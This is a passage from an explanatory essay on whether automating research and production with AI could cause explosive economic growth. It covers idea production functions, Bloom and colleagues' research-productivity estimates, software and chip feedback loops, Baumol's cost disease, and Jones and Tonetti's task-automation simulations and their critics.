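They put this cost at about 15,000 dollars, based on the price of AI chips and an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. Growth then passes the threshold if people save at least 20 percent of output. This is an AK economy with A of about 1.5, so growth is very fast but constant.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. The calculation leaves out depreciation, which at 5 percent a year would cut growth from 30 to 25 percent. Computers lose value faster than that, and Erdil and Besiroglu noted that depreciation of 30 percent would require a saving rate of 40 percent. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as they assumed, which is within the range they considered, people would have to save all their income. They also left out the cost of robot bodies. But they expected the price of computing to keep falling, halving about every two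 and a half years.

Their other reason was that partial automation could cause a large one-time rise in output. In the task economy with an elasticity of one half, automating 90 percent of tasks raises the ceiling on output to 100 times what workers could produce alone. If output rose that much within about 17 years, growth would average more than 30 percent a year and then fall back. But reaching the ceiling would take almost unlimited machine work in the automated tasks, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware that then existed could run at most 100 million digital workers. They considered this argument weaker than their others.

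Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even", and warned against high confidence in that figure. Their estimate is not fully independent of Davidson's, since Open Philanthropy supported their work and Davidson commented on it. Both estimates are personal judgments about whether the premises of the growth models will hold, since the models don't include probabilities for those premises.

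## Whether automated research can outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas

Continuing technical progress is the premise behind those probabilities with the longest record to check. Technology in rich countries has improved fairly steadily for more than a century, but only because ever more people have worked on it. If machines took over research, their numbers could grow much faster than the number of human researchers ever has. Whether technology would then accelerate depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

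### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split technical progress into two factors:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

Many growth models treat research productivity as constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can raise technology by the same percentage every year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests this assumption for the United States, measuring technology by total factor productivity. It divides spending on research and other intellectual products, such as software, books and films, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth rate of technology has fallen by somewhat less than half. Research productivity, which is the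 growth rate divided by the number of researchers, has therefore fallen by a factor of 41.

Figures for a whole economy can mislead. If firms make more kinds of product, the economy needs more researchers even when research on each product is as productive as ever. The team therefore also studied single products, diseases and companies. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a regularity known as Moore's law, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues gives these estimates:

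| What researchers were improving | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in the whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Company sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

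The ranges for crops come from two measures of research effort. The last column, β, is the percentage by which research productivity falls when technology improves by 1 percent. β is low for chips even though research productivity fell quickly, because chip density grew by about 35 percent a year, so each improvement made the next only slightly harder. In the published version of the study, β for the whole economy is 3.1.

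Research productivity did not fall in every case. Research on cotton became more productive by one measure. For cancer as a whole, the years of life saved per scientific publication fell by only 0.6 percent a year between 1975 and 2006, although the years saved per clinical trial fell by 5.7 percent a year. Research productivity on cancer rose until the mid-1980s. The company sample includes only listed firms that report research spending. The main results leave out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, but including them hardly changes the decline. Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund later applied the method to firms in Germany and China and found falling research productivity there too.

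A more important dispute is over why measured research productivity has fallen. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that as research employed a larger share of the population, the average researcher became less able. That would explain part of the decline, and the difficulty of finding ideas would be growing more slowly than the raw figures imply. Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams, apparently because they had more to learn before they could add anything new. Neither problem necessarily affects machines, since a company can copy its most capable model along with its training.

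### Why steady progress needs ever more research

Charles Jones built this difficulty into growth theory in 1995. In his idea production function, the growth rate of technology A is

growth of A = c R^λ / A^β

where R is research effort and c is a constant. If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. A lower λ means that some of them duplicate one another's work. With a positive β, progress slows as technology advances unless research effort grows.

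For technology to grow at a steady rate, the rise in R^λ must exactly offset the rise in A^β, which requires

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research inside the economy produces the progress, but in the long run research effort can grow only as fast as the population, which the model takes as given. The formula also shows that data on research effort and technology can be used to estimate only the ratio λ/β, not λ and β separately. Trammell and Korinek put the ratio at about one third, based on the work of Bloom's team. At that ratio, research effort has to grow by about 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent. Ekerdt and Wu estimate a ratio of about three fifths after adjusting for the decline in researchers' average ability.

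Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3, and technology is growing by 1 percent a year when the number of researchers stops rising. Progress then slows to 0.5 percent a year after 33 years and 0.25 percent after a century. It never stops, but technology improves by only 59 percent over the century, compared with 170 percent at the old rate.

### When capital does the research

Research effort need not depend on population if machines can supply it. Suppose the population is fixed and output is proportional to AK^α, where α is the capital exponent. Let capital also contribute to research, with an exponent ξ:

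growth of A = c K^ξ / A^β

When saving and depreciation rates are constant, capital tends to rise in proportion to output. Putting K in place of output gives K proportional to AK^α, and so K proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Using this in the research equation gives

growth of A proportional to A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

If the exponent on the right is positive, each advance in technology speeds up the next, and output becomes infinite in a finite time. The condition for this Type II explosion is therefore

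ξ/(1 − α) > β

Capital lags behind output when growth accelerates, but this doesn't change the condition. If the two sides are equal, growth is constant. If β is larger, growth fades unless the population grows.

When machines do all the research, ξ equals λ, and the condition becomes α > 1 − λ/β. If λ/β is one third, α must exceed two thirds. The conventional α is one third, so machines would have to take over more than half the work people now do in production, assuming an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. With Ekerdt and Wu's ratio of three fifths, α would have to exceed 0.4, and machines would need to take over only a tenth of that work.

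Automating research alone is not enough to make growth keep accelerating at either estimate. If α stays at one third and λ/β is also one third, population growth of n percent a year supports long-run technology growth of n/3 with human researchers. With machine researchers, effort grows as fast as capital, which grows by n plus 1.5 times the growth of technology. Solving for technology growth gives 2n/3, which is twice the old rate but still constant. Trammell and Korinek, who measure technology by how much more productive it makes workers, get a rise from n/3 to n/2. With a constant population, technology growth eventually falls toward zero in both versions.

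Research could still expand rapidly in the first years after it was automated. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The combined capacity of these chips had been doubling every ten months. Spending on information equipment is less than 2 percent of American GDP, so it could rise a great deal.

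If research effort jumped tenfold and stayed there, with λ at 1 and β at 3, annual technology growth would initially rise from 1 percent to 10 percent. It would fall to 2.5 percent after ten years and return to 1 percent after thirty, when technology would be at 2.15 times its starting level. Trammell and Korinek think such a boom would probably not end this way in practice, because it would speed up the invention of machines that can also do the rest of the economy's work.

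Once production is fully automated, α is one and the condition holds however hard ideas are to find, as long as capital contributes something to research. But the difficulty still affects the timing. In the AK economy with a saving rate of 0.2, depreciation of 0.05, an initial A of 0.35 and technology again starting by growing 1 percent a year, output initially grows 3 percent a year. If a fixed number of people do all the research, output growth rises to 6.4 percent after a century and takes more than 4,000 years to reach 30 percent. If machines do the research and their effort grows in proportion to capital, output growth reaches 30 percent after about 82 years, and output becomes infinite after about 97.

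The falling productivity of research is a strong objection to the idea that automating research alone would make growth explode. In an economy where machines do all the work, it can delay an explosion for decades but not prevent it.

### Chips and software

AI research might escape the objection sooner, because the machines would improve the inputs to their own work. Moore's law implies a β of 0.2 for chips if λ is 1, and so a λ/β of about 5. Trammell and Korinek note that if chips were the only input to chip research, automated research could easily make growth explode. Their estimate assumes that progress in other industries did not help chip designers. If better lasers, chemicals and design software helped, the true ratio is lower.

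Improving software doesn't even require new chips. The number of virtual researchers is the computing power available multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. With computing power fixed, research effort is proportional to A, and the idea production function becomes

growth of A proportional to A^(λ−β)

Growth in software efficiency then explodes if λ/β is above one. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast software has improved with how fast the number of software researchers has grown. The computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, and the research workforce has probably grown more slowly than that, which implies a ratio above one. They concluded that the first AI systems that can fully automate AI development might create far more advanced ones within months.

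The estimate counts people as the only research input, but AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. The ratio would be about 0.6 if computing power had limited past progress, research computing had grown as fast as the total stock, and software efficiency had doubled every year. It would be about 0.9 with a faster estimate of efficiency growth cited in the same article, in which the computation needed falls by two thirds a year. Both ratios are too low for software to explode on its own.

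Ord points out that models of this kind describe an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence, because they let the number of AI researchers grow but not their ability. AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, so he regards the models as something of a lower bound.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production, in which AI helps make more chips. The chip production loop depends least on new ideas, and it resembles the AK model in that machines help build more machines. These odds are the researchers' judgments about AI progress, which might accelerate for years before the wider economy did.

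### A network of research sectors

Progress in one field also helps research in others. Better chips let AI systems do more work on software, medicine or factory design, and the extra output pays for more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled the economy as a network of sectors, each with its own rate at which ideas get harder to find. In their model, growth explodes if the technological links between sectors and the economic link from output back to research are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

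Whether automated research can outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas depends on labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector and the share of tasks automated. The estimates of those returns come from Bloom's team and from work on software efficiency. If machines take over the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive when that share reaches only about 13 percent. Automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate.

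A rough calculation with the figures above shows why the threshold is so low. Let machines do a share b of the tasks in every sector, with an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. A 1 percent rise in the number of AI workers then increases the amount of work done in each sector, including research, by b percent. In the long run this has three effects:

- Chips improve by 5b percent, because λ/β for chips is about 5.
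- Software improves by b percent, if its ratio is one.
- Output rises by 1.5b percent. The extra work and the equipment that goes with it account for b, and better technology outside the AI industry for 0.5b.

Higher output buys more chips, better chips do more computation, and better software needs less of it, so each adds AI workers in proportion. The initial 1 percent rise therefore leads to a further rise of 7.5b percent. Every round is larger than the last if 7.5b is more than one, which means b must be above 1/7.5, or about 13 percent.

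Two thirds of that 7.5 comes from chips. If λ/β for chips were 1 instead of 5, the total would be 3.5b and the threshold about 29 percent. The result thus relies heavily on the record of one industry, and on the assumption that its own researchers were responsible for its progress. Davidson and his co-authors likewise find that automating a task in hardware research brings an explosion about ten times closer than automating one in the production of final goods. (The rough calculation gives five times.)

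In another of their simulations, machines do all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Most of the feedback comes from software. In the rough calculation, software's feedback alone is just strong enough to sustain itself, and the other sectors add about a third. But an economy barely past the threshold could take many decades to explode, so knowing that it has crossed the threshold is little help in predicting growth in the near future.

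The assumption that the elasticity is one matters most, because it means that 1 percent more AI workers always adds b percent to the work done, however many there already are. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks left to people limit the total, and each further 1 percent increase in AI workers adds less. Suppose machines do a fifth of tasks, equal work goes into every task, and the elasticity is one half. At first, 1 percent more AI workers adds 0.2 percent to the work done. After the number of AI workers rises tenfold, it adds only 0.024 percent, and the feedback is far too weak for an explosion.

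Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening", citing Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, and they believe such bottlenecks matter. They reply that machines would keep taking over new tasks, and that explosive growth remains possible if this happens fast enough. That is right in theory, but it means that in an economy with bottlenecks, automation would have to keep rising beyond 13 percent for growth to explode.

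### Whether a million researchers can work at once

All these calculations assume that more research effort always brings faster progress. The economist Philip Trammell disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A second laboratory that repeats the first one's work discovers nothing, whereas a second factory can add to output by making the same goods as the first. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

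In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results. This technology includes simulators that allow many tests at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology as a whole, growth explodes later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once, without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

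Historical data cannot rule out the last case. Technology has grown at a steady rate while the number of researchers has multiplied, which could mean either that ideas have become much harder to find or that extra researchers have added very little all along. In the second account, λ and β are both close to zero, which can't be determined from their ratio alone. Trammell and Korinek describe a version in which the rate of progress approaches a ceiling as research effort grows, and machines only bring it to the ceiling sooner.

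The main reply is that machines may be much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental results without years of training. Extra computing power can also be used to build larger AI systems instead of more of them, whereas people can't enlarge their brains. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl suggest that if discoveries come from combining existing ideas, progress may slow partly because a human mind can consider only so many at a time, and that a larger AI system could consider more.

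Trammell accepts that automation could bring a large one-time gain in coordination, but this would raise the ceiling without removing it. He also notes that copies of one model tend to share its biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer directions than a smaller but more varied group, although developers could eventually make them more diverse. He still thinks a technological explosion is probable once research is automated. He mainly objects to forecasts of when it will happen, because hardly anyone has measured how well research can be divided. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much they achieve in a fixed time.

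### Experiments and data

Some knowledge comes only from using technology. Engineers learn how a machine fails by running it, and recent AI models depend heavily on text that people had already put on the internet. Trammell and Korinek suggest that information from real economic activity may be a gross complement to research effort. In that case, even a great many brilliant AI researchers would eventually run short of things to learn from.

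This is a serious problem for an explosion in software alone, where research effort multiplies while the rest of the economy stays much the same, but less so for a fully automated economy. If the scarce input to research grows in proportion to output, as records of work might, the earlier condition applies with output in place of computing power. The pace of discovery would then depend on the physical economy, which grows more slowly than software but can itself accelerate. Experiments that take a fixed time, such as a clinical trial with a five-year follow-up, are harder to speed up this way.

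### The reward for innovating

Firms pay for research because a better product earns them profits until a rival copies or surpasses it. When one innovator replaces another, economists call it "creative destruction". If automated research helped rivals catch up much faster, each innovator's lead would shrink, disappearing entirely if progress were infinitely fast, and firms would have less reason to invest in research.

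Trammell and Korinek point out that many models of creative destruction already treat capital as the only input to research and still don't predict explosive growth. The supply of researchers never limited growth in these models, so automating research doesn't change their predictions. Aghion and his co-authors constructed a case in which partial automation slows growth. Innovation takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one. Firms then have less time to profit from success in the other stage, so they invest less in it.

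Automation also lowers the cost that those profits have to cover. A firm that spends $10 million on a project earning $2 million a year needs a five-year lead to break even. If automation cuts both the lead and the cost to a fifth, the firm still breaks even. Governments can also fund research that no firm would find profitable, as they do now. Trammell notes that AI researchers, unlike human ones, would presumably not leave a company to found a competitor, which in some growth models would speed up progress enormously. Creative destruction could hold back private research, but it sets a strict limit only if leads shorten faster than research becomes cheaper and nobody else pays for it.

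### When people were the accumulable input

An economy that turns output into researchers would have a feedback similar to the one that operated for most of history, when higher output brought more people and so more ideas. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used the historical feedback to explain why the growth rate of the world's population had risen roughly in proportion to its size over a million years.

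Kremer's economy obeys the same explosion condition, with people in place of capital and land as the fixed input. If λ/β had been one third, as in modern estimates, population growth alone could have made growth accelerate only if land's exponent in production was below one third. That condition is hard to meet in farming economies, where land mattered far more than it does today. Either ideas were easier to find relative to the effort people put in, or something besides population growth helped speed up progress. The early record is too uncertain to show which. It supports the claim that growth can accelerate when an economy can produce more of whatever does its research, but it can't be used to estimate λ/β for machines.

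## How tasks that machines cannot do limit growth

Even if machines could supply ideas, software and factory goods in any quantity, people might still have to do a few necessary jobs. The number of people available to do those jobs would then limit output, however much capital the economy had. Economists studied this problem long before AI by looking at kinds of work that had hardly changed for centuries.

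### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, William Baumol and William Bowen examined the finances of theatres and orchestras. Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in his lifetime, while a factory worker now produces many times more. Orchestras still have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep going to concerts anyway, a growing share of their spending goes to the work whose productivity improves least. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects teaching and nursing.

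The disease slows growth when the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one. Suppose output depends equally on a task that machines do, in the amount M, and a task that people do, in the amount H. With σ at one half,

Y = 1 / (0.5/M + 0.5/H)

If H stays at 1 while M rises, the results are:

| Output of the machine task (M) | Total output | Machine task's share of income | Growth of total output if M grows 10% a year |
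|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 0.1% |
| unlimited | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

A task contributes to total growth its own growth rate times its share of income. As the machine task becomes plentiful, its price falls faster than its quantity rises, so its share of income shrinks and its growth adds less to the total. Total output can never exceed 2. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were one or more, output would have no ceiling.

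Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on a similar idea in 1993. He named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although the rest of the shuttle worked.

### Steady growth as automation approaches 100 percent

The same mechanism keeps growth and income shares steady in the task model of Aghion and colleagues. With σ at one half, L workers there are as productive as L/(1 − b)² workers without automation, where b is the share of tasks that machines can do. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, 1 − b shrinks by 1 percent a year and this effective labour grows by 2 percent. As b approaches one, the production function approaches

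Y = A / (1/K + 1/effective labour)

The economy then behaves like a Solow economy in which technology makes workers 2 percent more productive each year, and output and capital grow at the same rate. With a saving rate of 0.2 and depreciation of 0.05, investment supports that growth when output is 0.35 times the capital stock. Capital's share of income in this formula is Y/(AK), so if A is 1, capital's owners receive 35 percent and workers 65 percent. These figures hardly change as the share of tasks done by machines rises from 95 to 99.9 percent.

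The shares of income going to capital and labor stay steady because two forces offset each other. Automating a task gives capital's owners a new source of income, which raises their share. But capital also becomes more plentiful in the tasks it already does, so those tasks get cheaper, which lowers capital's share.

The balance between automation and the cost disease depends on how fast tasks are automated, a rate that Aghion and colleagues assumed to be constant. If machines took over 3 percent of the remaining tasks each year, growth would be 6 percent and capital's share 55 percent. Above 7.5 percent a year, effective labour would grow faster than people could accumulate capital. Labour's share would fall to zero, and output would approach AK and grow at 15 percent a year, even though people would always have some tasks left. In *Data-Driven Automation*, where the pace of automation depends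 on data and capital, automation outweighs the cost disease when tasks are complements, so capital's share keeps rising.

### The value of infinite productivity

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to measure how much weak links matter. They consider an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stays the same.

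For any σ below one, the production function can be written as

Y^(−m) = the sum of one term for each task, where m = (1 − σ)/σ

Each term gets smaller as the output of its task rises. Under competition, a task's share of income equals its share of this sum. Now let a group of tasks that earns the share x of all income become infinitely productive. Its terms fall to zero, so only the fraction 1 − x of the sum remains. Solving for output gives

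new output / old output = (1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent is one, and the formula works like a calculation of travel time. If a commuter spends a third of a journey on the train and the train becomes instantaneous, the journey still takes two thirds as long as before, so the commuter can make 1.5 times as many journeys in the same time.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of income (x) | Output multiplied by, σ = 0.3 | Output multiplied by, σ = 0.5 |
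|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 |
| Cognitive labour | one third | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| 95 percent of all tasks | 95% | 3.6 | 20 |

Cognitive labour here means all work that a person could do remotely on a computer. Jones and Tonetti put its share of labour income at half. Even an unlimited amount of it would raise output by only 19 percent if σ is 0.3.

That figure understates the eventual gain because the formula does not account for workers changing jobs. If half the workforce moved from cognitive work into the remaining human tasks, the amount of work done in those tasks would double. If σ is 0.3 and capital earns the other third of income, output would then be 48 percent higher instead of 19 percent. Investment would also rise with income. Once capital had grown in the same proportion as output, output would be 2.7 times its starting level, or four times if σ is 0.5.

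These larger gains would take time. Capital takes decades to build up in the Solow model, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that a software engineer may find it hard to become an electrician. The gains also happen only once. Weak links therefore limit output under partial automation, but the limit can be several times today's output, and growth toward it could be fast.

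Another reason the software estimate is low is that it counts only the tasks that software already does. If software were free, firms would also use it to automate other work.

### Evidence on how easily tasks replace one another

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, but the gain from infinitely productive cognitive labour is very sensitive to this choice. If σ were 0.75, output would rise more than threefold even if everyone stayed in their old jobs, and if σ were 1, output would be infinite.

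They argue that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is an upper bound on σ. When machines become cheaper relative to workers, firms buy more machines for the tasks that machines already do and also use machines for some tasks that people had been doing. The elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, while σ includes only the first. A literature review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues found an average estimate of 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labour. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Alwyn Young found about 0.4 to 0.5.

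Other evidence comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income paid for the use of computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. When something becomes much cheaper and people spend a smaller share of income on it, its elasticity is normally below one.

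But the fall is far too small to come from a σ of 0.3 alone. With that σ, if computers had kept doing the same tasks, a hundredfold fall in the price of computing would have cut their share of income by about 96 percent. Either σ is closer to one, or computers took over many new tasks as they got cheaper. Jones and Tonetti's model implies the second explanation, but the income share alone is not enough to show which is right.

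Charles Jones has used different values of σ in different work. Korinek, Jones and colleagues set σ at 0.5, based on an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and report that published estimates range from below one to above one. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes another of Jones's calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, this time assumed to be half of all inputs, and output rises by 19 percent. That result corresponds to a σ of 0.2. With a σ of 0.3, output would rise by 35 percent, and with 0.5 it would double.

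### How much past growth came from automation

In the first half of *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth. The NBER, an American research organization, issued the newest version on 23 November 2026. The figures here are from the March 2026 draft unless another date is given, and they changed noticeably between drafts.

In their model, people or machines can do any given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm automates a task at the moment when a machine costs exactly as much as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Productivity growth is therefore

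baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline combines people's improvement at their tasks with all other sources of productivity growth. In American private business between 1950 and 2023, total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital earned 35 percent of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people and that the baseline was at most −0.1 percent a year, which means machines account for essentially all of the growth.

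If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had still improved as fast as they did, at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely productive at the third of tasks already automated by 1950, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent.

To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines were doing in each decade, which no statistical office records. They used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool, to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business was 33 percent in 1950, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7 percent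 of the tasks still done by people each year.

This measure is the least reliable part of the study. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the estimated lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the baseline would rise to as much as 1.1 percent, enough to explain nearly all growth without automation. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are hard for machines.

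### Simulations of the future

The second half of the study uses this history to make a forecast. In its model, output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines and, much more slowly, people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, the saving rate at 0.2 and depreciation at 0.05. In line with the work of Bloom's team, they assume that a 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent. They also assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

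The simulation has two versions. In one, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines improve relative to people as they have in private business as a whole. In the other, AI breaks with that pattern, and machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
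| Remaining tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | about 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Index of increasing returns | 0.95 | 2.06 |

For each version, they considered three possibilities for the last tasks.

In the simulations, 3 percent of tasks always need people. Capital eventually becomes so plentiful in the other 97 percent that labour's share of income rises to 100 percent. Growth falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve.

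In one scenario, wages rise until machines are cheaper than people at every task, so machines take over all tasks by a definite date. Labour's share of income falls to zero, and growth accelerates without limit.

The share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income stays close to 36 percent. Whether growth accelerates without limit depends on the index in the table.

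The second possibility is the AK economy of full automation, in which research keeps improving the machines. This raises A, so growth speeds up every year. In the slower version, machines improve by about 4.1 percent a year, counting both people's own improvement and the machines' lead over them. If that rate held after full automation and A started at 0.35, growth would begin at about 6 percent and pass 30 percent after 36 years. Growth would rise faster than this because higher output would fund more research, and output would become infinite in a finite time.

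If automation continues at its historical pace, all three paths look the same for about 75 years, so whether machines can do the very last tasks has almost no effect on growth this century. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

If machines everywhere improved as quickly as computers have, growth would pass 6 percent by 2030 and, unless some tasks always need people, output would become infinite shortly before 2060. These dates assume that the faster improvement began in 2020 and had already doubled the growth rate. They are better read as an interval of roughly forty years between the start of the faster improvement and the explosion in output.

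### The index of increasing returns

The index, written Φ, measures how strongly output feeds back on itself when the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. It is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when a 1 percent rise in output is spent in the usual proportions on research and capital. In the model,

Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × θ)

The third is the effect of research spending on ideas. A 1 percent rise in the stock of ideas makes people 0.5 percent better at their tasks and machines θ percent better. The improvement in machines is weighted by 0.57, the ratio of capital's income to labour's. Φ is 0.95 when θ is 4.13, as in private business, and 2.06 when θ is 9.96, as in the computer industry.

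If Φ is above one, each round of feedback is larger than the one before, and growth explodes even with a constant population. If it is below one, growth approaches

Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is the growth rate of the population. With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1 percent a year, that is 19 percent a year, although the economy takes centuries to get close to it.

Long-run growth is extremely sensitive to Φ when Φ is near one. Growth would approach 9 percent if Φ were 0.90 and 49 percent if it were 0.98. If the population stopped growing, economic growth would approach zero for any Φ below one. In the January draft Φ was above one, so the same history implied explosive growth. Balsinde's February seminar summary, *Past Automation and Future AI*, gives infinite income in about two centuries under full automation. Nobody can measure task automation accurately enough to say whether Φ is above or below one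 for the American economy.

The forecasts for the next few decades changed much less. The January draft put output in 2060 at 19 percent above the old trend, the March draft at 13 percent, and the slides for a May talk, Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, at 15 percent. The forecast for the faster version changed more, with predicted growth in 2040 rising from 9.6 percent in the March draft to 13 percent in the May slides.

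Low substitution between tasks slows growth even in the faster version. In an ordinary Type II equation with growth starting at 4.2 percent and the same strength of feedback, output would reach infinity in about 23 years. The simulation takes about 40 years because machines must first take over the tasks that hold output back.

### Whether past automation is a guide

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links limit growth but dispute how long the links will last. The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that growth will be at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In that case, σ between human and machine tasks would soon stop mattering. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that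 learn many kinds of task at once.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) similarly argues that the usual forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that full automation will not happen, and so are claims about technology rather than economics. This is nearly right, but Jones and Tonetti do simulate full automation. At the historical pace, it arrives too late to affect growth much this century. Their forecast of slow growth therefore depends on the speed of automation as much as on σ.

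*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) lists features missing from the model. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, but inventors have most to gain from working on the bottlenecks, where wages are highest. The model also has no separate feedback from AI to better AI, and it assumes AI will not change the productivity of research. If AI helps scientists choose better experiments or combine earlier work, both λ and β could change in ways that speed up growth.

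The first of these objections is weaker than it looks, because inventors have always had a reason to automate expensive tasks, and the historical rate of automation already reflects this. Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input beside people and capital. But the model already treats a digital worker as a kind of capital, so the addition would change the results only if digital workers could be built much faster than other machines. The model's omission of feedback from AI to AI is more serious, because much of the explosion in Davidson and colleagues' simulations comes from software.

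Jones replies to the optimists with examples of slow automation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for self-driving cars in 2005, and the cars are still spreading more than twenty years later. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* lists other jobs that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will be better than people at whichever of these jobs matter for growth.

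The evidence for that date comes largely from software, where AI agents complete longer and longer tasks. It is weak evidence about the cost and reliability of a robot working in an unfamiliar home. But the examples of radiologists and cars are also limited evidence, because both involved systems built for a single job. General-purpose machines could take over many of the remaining tasks at about the same time. If so, the slow, steady decline in human tasks since 1950 would be a poor guide to the pace of future automation.

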